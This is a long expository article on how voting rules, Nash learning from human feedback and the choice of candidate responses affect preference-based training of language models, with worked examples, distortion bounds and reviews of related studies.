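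Some developers already use something like Copeland's rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other votes as noise. If these choices match the population's majority preferences, a reward model fitted to them ranks a Condorcet winner first under any μ that includes it, because that response never loses. But a small group of raters may choose differently from the population. If 55% of the population prefers A to C, a majority of three random raters will still prefer C 43% of the time.

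Adding a clone can still change the winner under Copeland's rule. In the cycle where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each response has one victory. Adding a copy of Z gives Y a second victory, so Y wins.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery, in this literature, is a probability distribution over responses, which is also what a policy is for a single prompt. Define the margin of x over y as

M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x)

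A maximal lottery π is one that no other lottery π′ beats on average:

Σ π(x)·M(x, y)·π′(y) ≥ 0 for every π′

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. It is easier to picture as a game. Two players each pick a response in secret, a random rater compares the two, and the loser pays the winner one point. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that never loses points on average, whatever the other player does.

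Always playing A is such a strategy in the running example, since A has a margin of 0.30 over B and 0.10 over C. Where majorities form a cycle, each response loses to another, so the player has to randomize. For X, Y and Z with equal two-thirds majorities, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. For F, G and H, it gives F 42.5%, G 15% and H 42.5%. If a copy of H is added, H and its copy share the 42.5%, while F and G keep their probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries are consistent under cloning in general.

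Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model toward this kind of policy. Instead of a reward model, Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the share of raters who would prefer the first. They don't require these predictions to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so a preference model can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy

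π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)]

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a response from π beats one from π′. A policy that satisfies this is a Nash equilibrium of the game above. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is also a maximal lottery, as long as raters who are indifferent choose at random.

They then trained Gemma 2 2B this way on the simulated color preferences that had made RLHF switch from blue to red when green was added to the data. The new policy answered blue nearly every time, with or without green in the data. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, it gave each color about a third of the time, whereas RLHF converged on one arbitrary color.

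The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, closely resembles the training loop in which each round's candidates come from the latest model. Let π̃ be a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. One step is

π_next(y) ∝ π̃(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π̃))

The earlier loop used the current policy in both places. Mixing in the reference stops the policy from cycling when preferences are cyclic. With a KL penalty of strength λ and a suitably shrinking η, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is provably at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)) after T steps. The proof is for an idealized policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately.

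Munos and colleagues also tested a neural version of NLHF on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best variant beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time. They do not conclude that NLHF is better, because the two policies learned from different models of preference, which may have differed in quality.

### Rarely sampled and never sampled

With unlimited data and a flexible enough preference model, the best prediction for each pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response, no matter how often the pair appears in the data. The maximal lottery is therefore A for every μ that includes all three responses, even one that produces A once in a million draws.

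The maximal lottery doesn't depend on how often μ produces each response, but it does depend on which responses μ produces at all. If μ never produces A, the data contain only B and C, and the maximal lottery is B. A preference model could still predict how A would compare, but it would be extrapolating, just like a reward model scoring a kind of response that nobody compared. Munos and colleagues state their result only for responses within the support of the distributions that generated the data.

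Sampling frequency still matters when data are limited. Among 1,000 pairs from the sampler that evades 80% of the time, about 160 compare A with C, and there is a 9% chance that most of those votes favor C. With 10,000 pairs, that chance falls below one in 10,000. More data from the same sampler therefore correct the maximal lottery's mistake, but with standard fitting they only make it more certain that B will be ranked first.

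In practice, frequency can come back through the KL penalty. For NLHF with a penalty of strength λ, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/λ)

Suppose the evasive model is the reference policy and λ = 0.2. The equilibrium is then the point where the earlier training loop settled when developers refreshed the votes but kept the original reference, with B still ahead of A, because that point obeys the same equation. The preference model's predictions are right, and they don't depend on μ. The policy depends on it anyway if the model that wrote the candidates is also the one that the penalty protects. (A given λ also restrains NLHF more than RLHF, because win rates only range from zero to one and rewards have no such limit.)

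### How much satisfaction comparisons can secure

Choosing A over B follows the majority, but it might not satisfy people most on average, because comparisons contain little information about how strongly people feel. For example, everyone in one population might slightly prefer the second of two responses and pick it two-thirds of the time. In another population, half the raters might love the second response and always pick it, while the other half lean toward the first and pick the second a third of the time. The second response wins two-thirds of comparisons in both populations, but its average advantage is far larger in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to prove that no method can always recover average rewards, even from unlimited comparisons.

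Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction a training method can lose as a result. In their model, each user has their own utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

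For NLHF they prove that the distortion is at most

(β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

The proof is short. Consider the curve σ(β·d) − ½ for a utility difference d between 0 and 1. It bends downward, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope σ(β) − ½. It follows that for any two responses,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − (σ(β) − ½)·U(y)

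where U is average utility. Now let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the NLHF policy on average, so the left side is at least zero. The right side must be too, and rearranging it shows that the best average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times what NLHF achieves. That ratio equals the bound.

This argument uses only the true win rates, not the sampling distribution. The bound also holds when developers limit the KL divergence from a reference policy, as long as the trained policy is compared with the best policy within the same limit. That limit may prevent both policies from producing a response that the reference policy almost never writes, so the guarantee does not count the response's absence as a loss.

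| β | Chance that a user picks their worst option over their best | NLHF, at most | Standard training without a KL limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as choices become more consistent, because when users nearly always pick what they like better, strong and mild preferences produce the same votes. Some randomness helps because users make more mistakes when they care less.

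No method can guarantee less distortion than NLHF if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every response, including the special one, then wins half of its comparisons, so the data can't distinguish the special response from the rest. But its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. With many responses to choose from, any method will probably miss it. The ratio between these averages rises from 2.3 up to the bound as the second group's utilities get closer to zero and the first group shrinks to match.

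A method that collected several comparisons from each user might do better, since it could detect that the same people choose the special response every time. Gölz and colleagues show that neither NLHF nor standard training can overcome the limit this way.

### Three responses that mislead standard training

Standard training does much worse when developers limit how far the policy can move and μ differs greatly from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove this using three responses. In the version below, β is 4.6, and one response is excellent, one is decent and one has niche appeal.

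| | Excellent | Decent | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of users | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Utility for 5% of users | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Win rate against the excellent response | 50% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

Suppose the sampler writes the excellent response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The decent and niche responses are then nearly always compared against the excellent one, and they almost always lose. The niche response loses slightly less often because a few devoted users vote for it, so it gets a higher reward than the decent one. 70% of users prefer the decent response to the niche one, but the two are compared too rarely to affect the fit.

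This does harm only if training can't make the excellent response common. Suppose the reference policy writes the decent and niche responses about half the time each and almost never writes the excellent one. Moving nearly all the probability onto either of the first two produces a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69. If that is the most divergence allowed and the excellent response is rare enough, the policy can't make it common. Training then moves the probability onto the niche response, which has about a quarter of the decent one's average utility. NLHF would move it onto the decent response.

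The loss grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, a devoted minority of 0.02% is enough, and the policy ends up with about 1/500 of the utility it could have had, while the bound for NLHF is a factor of 5. The sampler also has to be more extreme, writing the excellent response more than 99.99% of the time.

Such extreme numbers are unlikely in a real dataset, but the mismatch is common. Developers create a gap between μ and the reference policy when they take candidates from stronger models, partly to show raters responses that their own model rarely writes. Most comparisons may then involve responses that the trained model can't yet produce, and the fit will be least accurate on comparisons between responses that it can produce.

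Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion of standard training can get when μ and the reference policy are the same. They know only that, for large β, it can reach at least about β, which is roughly twice the bound for NLHF. The evasive model in the running example falls under this open case when it both writes the candidates and serves as the reference.

If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. The bound for NLHF still holds as long as every pair has some chance of being drawn. Comparing every response with one fixed response does not meet that condition. Gölz and colleagues also apply their result to Arena's leaderboard, which ranks whole models with the same kind of fit and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

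All these bounds are for unlimited data. With n users, the main error term in the guarantee for NLHF is proportional to 1/(μ_min·√n), where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response. If the rarest response becomes ten times rarer, the guarantee needs a hundred times as many users, because a comparison between two rare responses becomes a hundred times rarer. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the guarantee is practically useless. A real preference model may need far less data, because it can generalize between similar texts, which the theory doesn't account for.

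### What the alternatives cost

Whether A should win is a value judgment. Far more raters put A last than put B last. If each rater's favorite has a utility of 1 and their last choice 0, B has the higher average utility only if second choices are worth more than 0.44. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which some developers may want from a chatbot that serves everyone. The case against standard fitting is strongest when it picks B because the model was evasive, and weaker when someone has decided that compromise answers are better.

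Maximal lotteries can also ignore minority preferences. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the lottery gives all the probability to the first. Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF suits diverse preferences, but in their example the preferences nearly form a cycle, and no response beats all the others. The equilibrium there divides the probability almost equally and changes smoothly as the groups change size, while RLHF switches abruptly from one response to another.

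Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the distortion bound for NLHF doesn't extend to groups within the population. They used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, gave each training method one simulated comparison per person, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They repeated the test with ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion in whichever group fared worst.

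| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, NLHF raised average satisfaction but left the worst-off group further from its own best option than a random draw did. Random choice did badly on the answers partly because two of the six were false. Randomizing is a reasonable safeguard when options differ mainly in taste, as with coffee, but a poor one when some of them are wrong.

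The groupwise method keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of their groups' lotteries. Developers must choose the groups beforehand, and the system must know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and they call both studies exploratory. Their method also gives people in different groups different answers, which changes what the model is for. That seems harmless for coffee but much less so for a disputed political question.

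A trained network may not keep the properties of the rule it is meant to follow. An and Du review experiments in which neural networks learned to reproduce a voting rule's winners very accurately but still often violated the principles behind the rule, especially on preferences unlike the training data. Maximal lotteries are provably clone-independent when win rates are exact, but a preference model that rates two paraphrases differently can break this property. Tripathi and colleagues found that style sways AI judges more when they compare responses side by side, so a pairwise rule that removes the influence of sampling frequency could increase the influence of style.

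Finally, keeping every pair separate takes many comparisons. In the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove, the number needed grows with the number of possible pairs if developers choose pairs at random. For 100 responses, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If one side of each comparison comes from the current policy and the other is picked at random from the remaining responses, the number needed grows only with the number of responses minus one, which is 99 here. The second method needs fewer comparisons because it focuses them on responses that the policy is likely to give.

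## Changing how candidates are generated

A maximal lottery doesn't depend on how often the sampler produced each response, but it can't choose a response that the sampler never produced. To show raters such a response, developers have to change where the candidates come from. They can prompt the model differently, ask people to write responses, or have a model search for text that suits particular groups. They can also keep the same candidates and change which pairs raters see.

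### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt that asks a model for five responses in a single reply, each with a stated probability. The prompt can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%. Community Alignment, which also asked for several responses at once, is by a different team.

The idea is that a heavily trained model gives the most typical reply to any request. If asked for a joke, it would give one very common joke. A request for five jokes with probabilities would instead produce a range of jokes, whose distribution may resemble that of the text the model first learned from. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average probabilities it stated were close to how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus. When asked for a state directly, it kept returning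 a few, such as California and Texas.

People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain in diversity for jokes, but on its own it produced almost none for stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the complicated prompt reduced quality more in the smaller models.

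These tests measured the outputs themselves, and none used them as candidates for raters. The closest to a training test was an experiment that fine-tuned small models on 1,000 synthetic mathematics questions per method. The models' average accuracy was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, and 36.1% after training on questions generated with Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using Verbalized Sampling to collect reinforcement learning data.

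The choice of model matters as well as the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many answers as they could to real users' prompts. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total. The best single model averaged 23.8%, while picking the best model for each prompt would have given 33.0%. A trained router that guessed which model to use reached 26.3%.

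With all these methods, a model still generates the candidates, but the developer's instructions have more influence on them. In the running example, the diplomatic answer B ranks first when the model usually evades. If a new prompt yields one response of each kind and raters compare all three pairs equally often, B still ranks first, but only narrowly. If the developer also sets a threshold that excludes the common evasive answer, perhaps only to increase variety, just A and B remain, and A ranks first.

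The stated probabilities also don't measure how common each opinion is among people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of having models simulate answers to the World Values Survey, and both understated how much people differ. A developer who wants candidates in particular proportions should use ordinary software to draw them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may describe the right proportions and still fail to follow them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) adds that making outputs more diverse doesn't necessarily make them match a target distribution.

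### Raters' preference for typical text

A wider pool helps a rare response less if raters mark it down for being unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that they do, and call this typicality bias. They connect it to psychological findings that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. In their model, raters' choices reflect the reward

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y)

where r_true measures how well the response does its job, and the base model's probability π_ref(y) measures how typical it is. With the base model as the reference policy, the ideal trained policy becomes

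π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/λ)·exp(r_true(y)/λ)

If α equals λ, the exponent is 2, so training turns 9-to-1 odds between two equally good responses into 81-to-1 odds.

They looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs from an early version of HelpSteer whose two responses raters had marked equally correct. A gap in typicality of one standard deviation raised the odds that raters found the more typical response more helpful by 42 to 47%, depending on which base model measured typicality. With β = 1, that is a reward gap of 0.35 to 0.39. At λ = 0.2, training would multiply the model's odds of producing the more typical response rather than the other by about 6 or 7.

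The comparison controls for correctness but not for clarity or tone, so typical text may be preferred partly because it reads better. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 54 to 62% of the time, but AI models supplied all the labels for one dataset and some for another.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the bias a fundamental cause of lost diversity, but their test of Tulu 3, an open model with public checkpoints, suggests that it isn't the main cause. On poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, before the model had seen any preference data. DPO then lowered it to 10.8%. With Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% throughout, so the trained model could still write much of what it no longer wrote by default.

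### Choosing pairs for what they can teach

Developers who have more pairs than they can afford to label can pick the most informative ones. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed pool of unlabeled pairs and try to learn which response people prefer in each, using as few labels as possible. After every batch of labels, their simpler method estimates the reward gap in each pair and puts a confidence interval around it. It then asks about the pair with the largest

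remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another has a gap of 0.1, give or take 0.6. Methods that use only the width of the interval would select the first pair for labeling, even though its interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the winner is already clear. The new method selects the second pair, which has a remaining uncertainty of 0.5 because its interval extends that far below zero.

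The new method can need far fewer labels. In an idealized case with d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the others with a gap of 1, a width-based method needs on the order of d/ε² labels and the new method d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels versus 200.

Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, training only a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. Across 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other selection methods. It also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

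This method puts the current reward model in charge of which questions raters see. That is safe under Zhao and Jun's assumption that some reward function fits the raters' choices exactly. The raters in the running example violate it, and then the result can depend on the first batch:

- If the first batch has equal numbers of all three comparisons, the fit puts B only 0.07 above A. The method asks for more comparisons of A with B, and because 65% of raters prefer A, the new labels put A first.
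- If the first batch is a large one from the evasive sampler, the fit puts B 1.28 above A, and the method treats that pair as settled. The smallest gap is between A and C, so the method keeps asking about those two, and B stays first.

Active selection also uses most of its labels on pairs where the preference is close. When a pair is close because raters want different things, more labels will measure the split precisely, but a single score still can't represent it. NVIDIA did the opposite with HelpSteer3, removing the samples on which raters disagreed most. Neither choice is neutral, and neither can add a response that is missing from the pool.

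### Letting people write the responses

Instructing a model to cover several views doesn't guarantee that it will. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study with 20 participants in Malaysia, asked a model for one response that agreed, one that disagreed and one that was balanced. On sensitive prompts, the model sometimes produced cautious, hedged responses instead.

Conitzer and colleagues note that raters could instead write the response they would most like to see, in effect choosing from all possible responses. In the running example, if every rater wrote a favorite, the pool would be 55% A, 35% B and 10% C. Evasions would be well below the 30% at which B overtakes A, so standard reward fitting would rank A first, however evasive the model is.

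People tend to write their first choice, though, and a good compromise may be nobody's first choice. Suppose 45% of raters like X best, 45% like Z best, and both groups put Y second. The other 10% like Y best. Y beats both X and Z in pairwise comparisons with 55% of the vote, but only one in ten written responses would be Y. If none of that 10% were among the writers, Y wouldn't be in the pool.

People also leave things out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzed what PRISM participants said, in their own words, they wanted from AI, and warns that they may not have mentioned qualities they take for granted. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South. A pool of responses written by people therefore depends on who was recruited and what came to mind. Some of those responses may also resemble a model's hedging. In *Bringing AI participation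 down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) quote a participant whose answer about an unwanted pregnancy took no side and advised finding an organization that wouldn't push the person into anything.

Editing a response takes less work than writing one from scratch. If a rater fixes one sentence in a model's response, the original and the edited version form a pair that differs only in that sentence. The pair therefore trains the reward model on exactly what the rater changed. But the rest of the response still comes from the model, and only one person supports the edit unless other raters vote on it.

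If developers always label the human text in such pairs as the winner, the reward model may learn to recognize human writing instead of learning what people prefer, much as the ideal reward in the *Olmo 3* recipe would measure which model wrote a response. Even if a human-written response scores highly because people prefer it, training may not make it common if the reference policy almost never produces it.

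### Searching for statements that represent people

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023) use a language model to look for options that people would support but nobody has proposed. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. They apply the method to opinion statements, not chatbot responses, to summarize what many people think in a short list, or slate.

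The method uses two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and returns how highly that person would rate the statement.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. For a group of 100 and r = 20, it looks for a statement that some 20 of them all rate highly. With r = 100, it looks for one that even the least satisfied person can accept.

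To represent n people with k statements, the process runs a generative query with r = n/k, adds the resulting statement to the slate, and assigns it to the n/k people who rate it highest. It then repeats these steps with those who don't yet have a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the queries are perfect, the slate satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. This means there is no group of n/k or more people who all rate the same statement at or above some level while each rating their assigned statement below that level. Suppose there were such a group. When its first member was assigned a statement, the whole group was still available, so the query could have returned the statement they all rate highly. Everyone assigned to the statement it did return must therefore rate that statement at or above the same level. This includes the first member, who was supposed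 to rate it lower.

The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a ballot. In the running example, a generative query about the 55% of raters who like A best could return A even if ordinary sampling almost never produced it.

It depends on each query to the model covering enough people at once. With 100 people and five statements, no number of queries is enough in the worst case if each can cover only 16 people. But if opinions have a reasonably simple structure, queries about a random sample are enough with high probability, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

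In practice, the queries are approximate. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and had GPT-4o predict how each would rate a statement on a scale from 0 to 6. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. Another test scored each statement by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted from any member of a random group of four participants. A generated statement scored higher than all four members' own statements 61% of the time. Because these ratings were predicted, the comparison doesn't show what the participants themselves would have preferred.

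The pilot then tested a slate of five statements on 100 new people. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write five statements from the same survey answers with a single prompt.

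| | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

It would have taken a group of 20 to violate the guarantee, so both slates passed, although the researchers could check complaints only against the statements on the other slate. The full process did somewhat better, but most of the result came from having a capable model read what people wrote. Participants put a lot of work into the survey, spending a median of 26 minutes on it.

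Prediction errors also limit the guarantee. According to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), if predicted ratings can be off by β points and generated statements can fall δ points short of the best one, no algorithm can guarantee that groups lose less than 2β + δ. (This β is not the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve.) So if each prediction is off by one point, a group could lose two points even if the generated statements are the best possible.

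Participants set much of the agenda here through their words, but a model interprets those words, and the researchers choose the topic and the number of statements. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting people vote on one another's statements as well as the generated ones. The slate would be accepted only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for complaint.

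### A group that ranks what a model wrote

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that looks for a single statement a whole group can endorse. Participants write their opinions on a social or political question, and the model drafts group statements based on them. The participants then criticize a draft, and the model revises it. As Fish and colleagues explain, the system uses Schulze's voting rule to combine rankings of the candidate statements. The rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, and it is independent of clones.

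The experiments involved 5,734 participants. *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Groups became less divided after AI mediation, but groups that discussed the questions without a mediator did not. The results also held in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's demographics.

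The group has more control than a typical rater because its members supply the raw material and can object to the drafts, but it doesn't set the agenda alone. Over several rounds of data collection, Tessler and colleagues trained the system to write statements that groups would approve of, so earlier participants influence what later ones see. Fish and colleagues report that in a 2022 forerunner by Bakker and others, reward models also picked the best of 16 drafts before a statement went forward. Aiming for high group approval favors common ground over a clear statement of a disagreement. *Toward building deliberative digital media* also raises the concern that showing people an AI-written consensus statement may be "leading the witness".

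### What are the alternatives?

Whether a missing response is a flaw in the vote depends on what the vote is supposed to be about, and Conitzer and colleagues consider several possibilities.

If the alternatives are only the few responses that raters see, none are missing. The vote settles which of them is better, and a problem arises only if training also treats the result as a judgment about other responses. If the alternatives are all the responses a model could give, the sample is used to estimate what people would say about the rest, so leaving out replies that mention faith is an error, like leaving a region out of an opinion poll. Preference training requires this second view because a reward model has to score every response.

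The alternatives could also be probability distributions over responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be fairer on controversial questions, where any one answer leaves out something relevant. Raters would find it hard to compare two distributions directly, but they can compare single responses and let a rule, such as a maximal lottery, choose the distribution. This loses some information, because a rater who sees one response at a time can't object that the model tells different people different things.

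As a compromise, Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that pick several winners, which a chatbot could present as a list of typical answers. The slate in the abortion pilot is similar to such a list. With a list, developers don't have to choose one winner for a disputed question, but a list is less useful to someone who wants help writing a letter.

### Can a pool of candidates be neutral?

Anyone who asks for diverse candidates has to decide which differences matter. Five descriptions of Paris can vary in length and tone but recommend the same things. Automatic measures of diversity involve the same decision. *More Is Not More* (2026) warns that responses can be far apart in an embedding because of their framing or supporting detail rather than because they express different opinions. Liu and colleagues use one model to judge whether two answers are distinct and a reward model to score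 their quality. If developers chose candidates by that measure, the preferences behind an old reward model would help determine which responses people judge when training a new one.

Giving every kind of response an equal share doesn't help either, because someone has to decide what counts as a kind, and reasonable choices produce different rankings. If a developer counts short and long blunt answers as two kinds, C's share falls from a third to a quarter and A ranks first. If the developer divides evasions into refusals and changes of subject, C's share rises to half and B ranks first by a wide margin.

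So every pool influences the result, including one produced by ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling looks neutral only because nobody had to write down a list of kinds of candidates. The model's training data determined which kinds would appear. If someone chooses the kinds deliberately, people can at least see what was decided and argue about it.

Another objection is that rare responses may be rare for good reason. A well-trained model seldom gives dangerous medical advice, and a prompt that asks for unlikely responses could make that advice more likely. In tests with factual questions, Verbalized Sampling gave a wider range of correct answers and almost no wrong ones, but those questions had many right answers and needed no reasoning. In programming answers, by contrast, the variety that was lost consisted mostly of mistakes.

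If developers leave out bad responses entirely, however, the reward model's scores for them will be guesses. Including a few that raters clearly reject can prevent this, but too many can distort the ranking of the good responses, as frequent evasions do for A and B. Developers can also screen out dangerous text before raters see it, provided they record what they removed. Screening out opinions that are merely unusual is much harder to defend.

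More varied responses also require more labels. Four kinds of response make 6 pairs, and eight kinds make 28. If a developer divides 1,000 labels evenly, each pair gets about 167 labels with four kinds and 36 with eight. If 55% of people prefer one kind of response in a pair, the chance that most of the pair's labels favor the other then rises from about 10% to about 27%. Reward models can offset some of this by pooling similar comparisons across prompts, and active selection can reduce the labels used on pairs with an obvious winner. Developers can also reserve the extra variety for prompts on which people are likely to disagree, and use fewer kinds of response for factual questions such as the boiling point of water.

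Since developers can't remove the influence of the candidate pool, they should disclose how they produced it. Mishra proposes that developers publish their voting rules, and the same reasoning applies to the candidates. A useful disclosure would include the models that wrote the responses, the prompts, temperatures and cutoffs, how the developer paired the responses, and which ones it discarded. Little of this would reveal anything about individual raters, though companies that treat preference data as a competitive advantage may resist.

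Developers can also check whether a ranking stays the same when the sampler changes. They group similar responses, estimate how often each group beats each of the others, and recalculate the average win rates for many different sampling distributions. If the same response leads under all of them, its lead doesn't depend on how often each kind of response is sampled. In the running example, the winner would change with how common evasions are, and the developer would have to say which result it wants and why.

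This check needs enough labels on the rare pairs, so a developer may have to collect more. It also cannot assess responses that are absent from the data. To find out whether good responses are missing, developers could gather some from other models and from people outside the original pool, and have raters compare them with the current winner. If raters often prefer the new responses, the original pool was too narrow.
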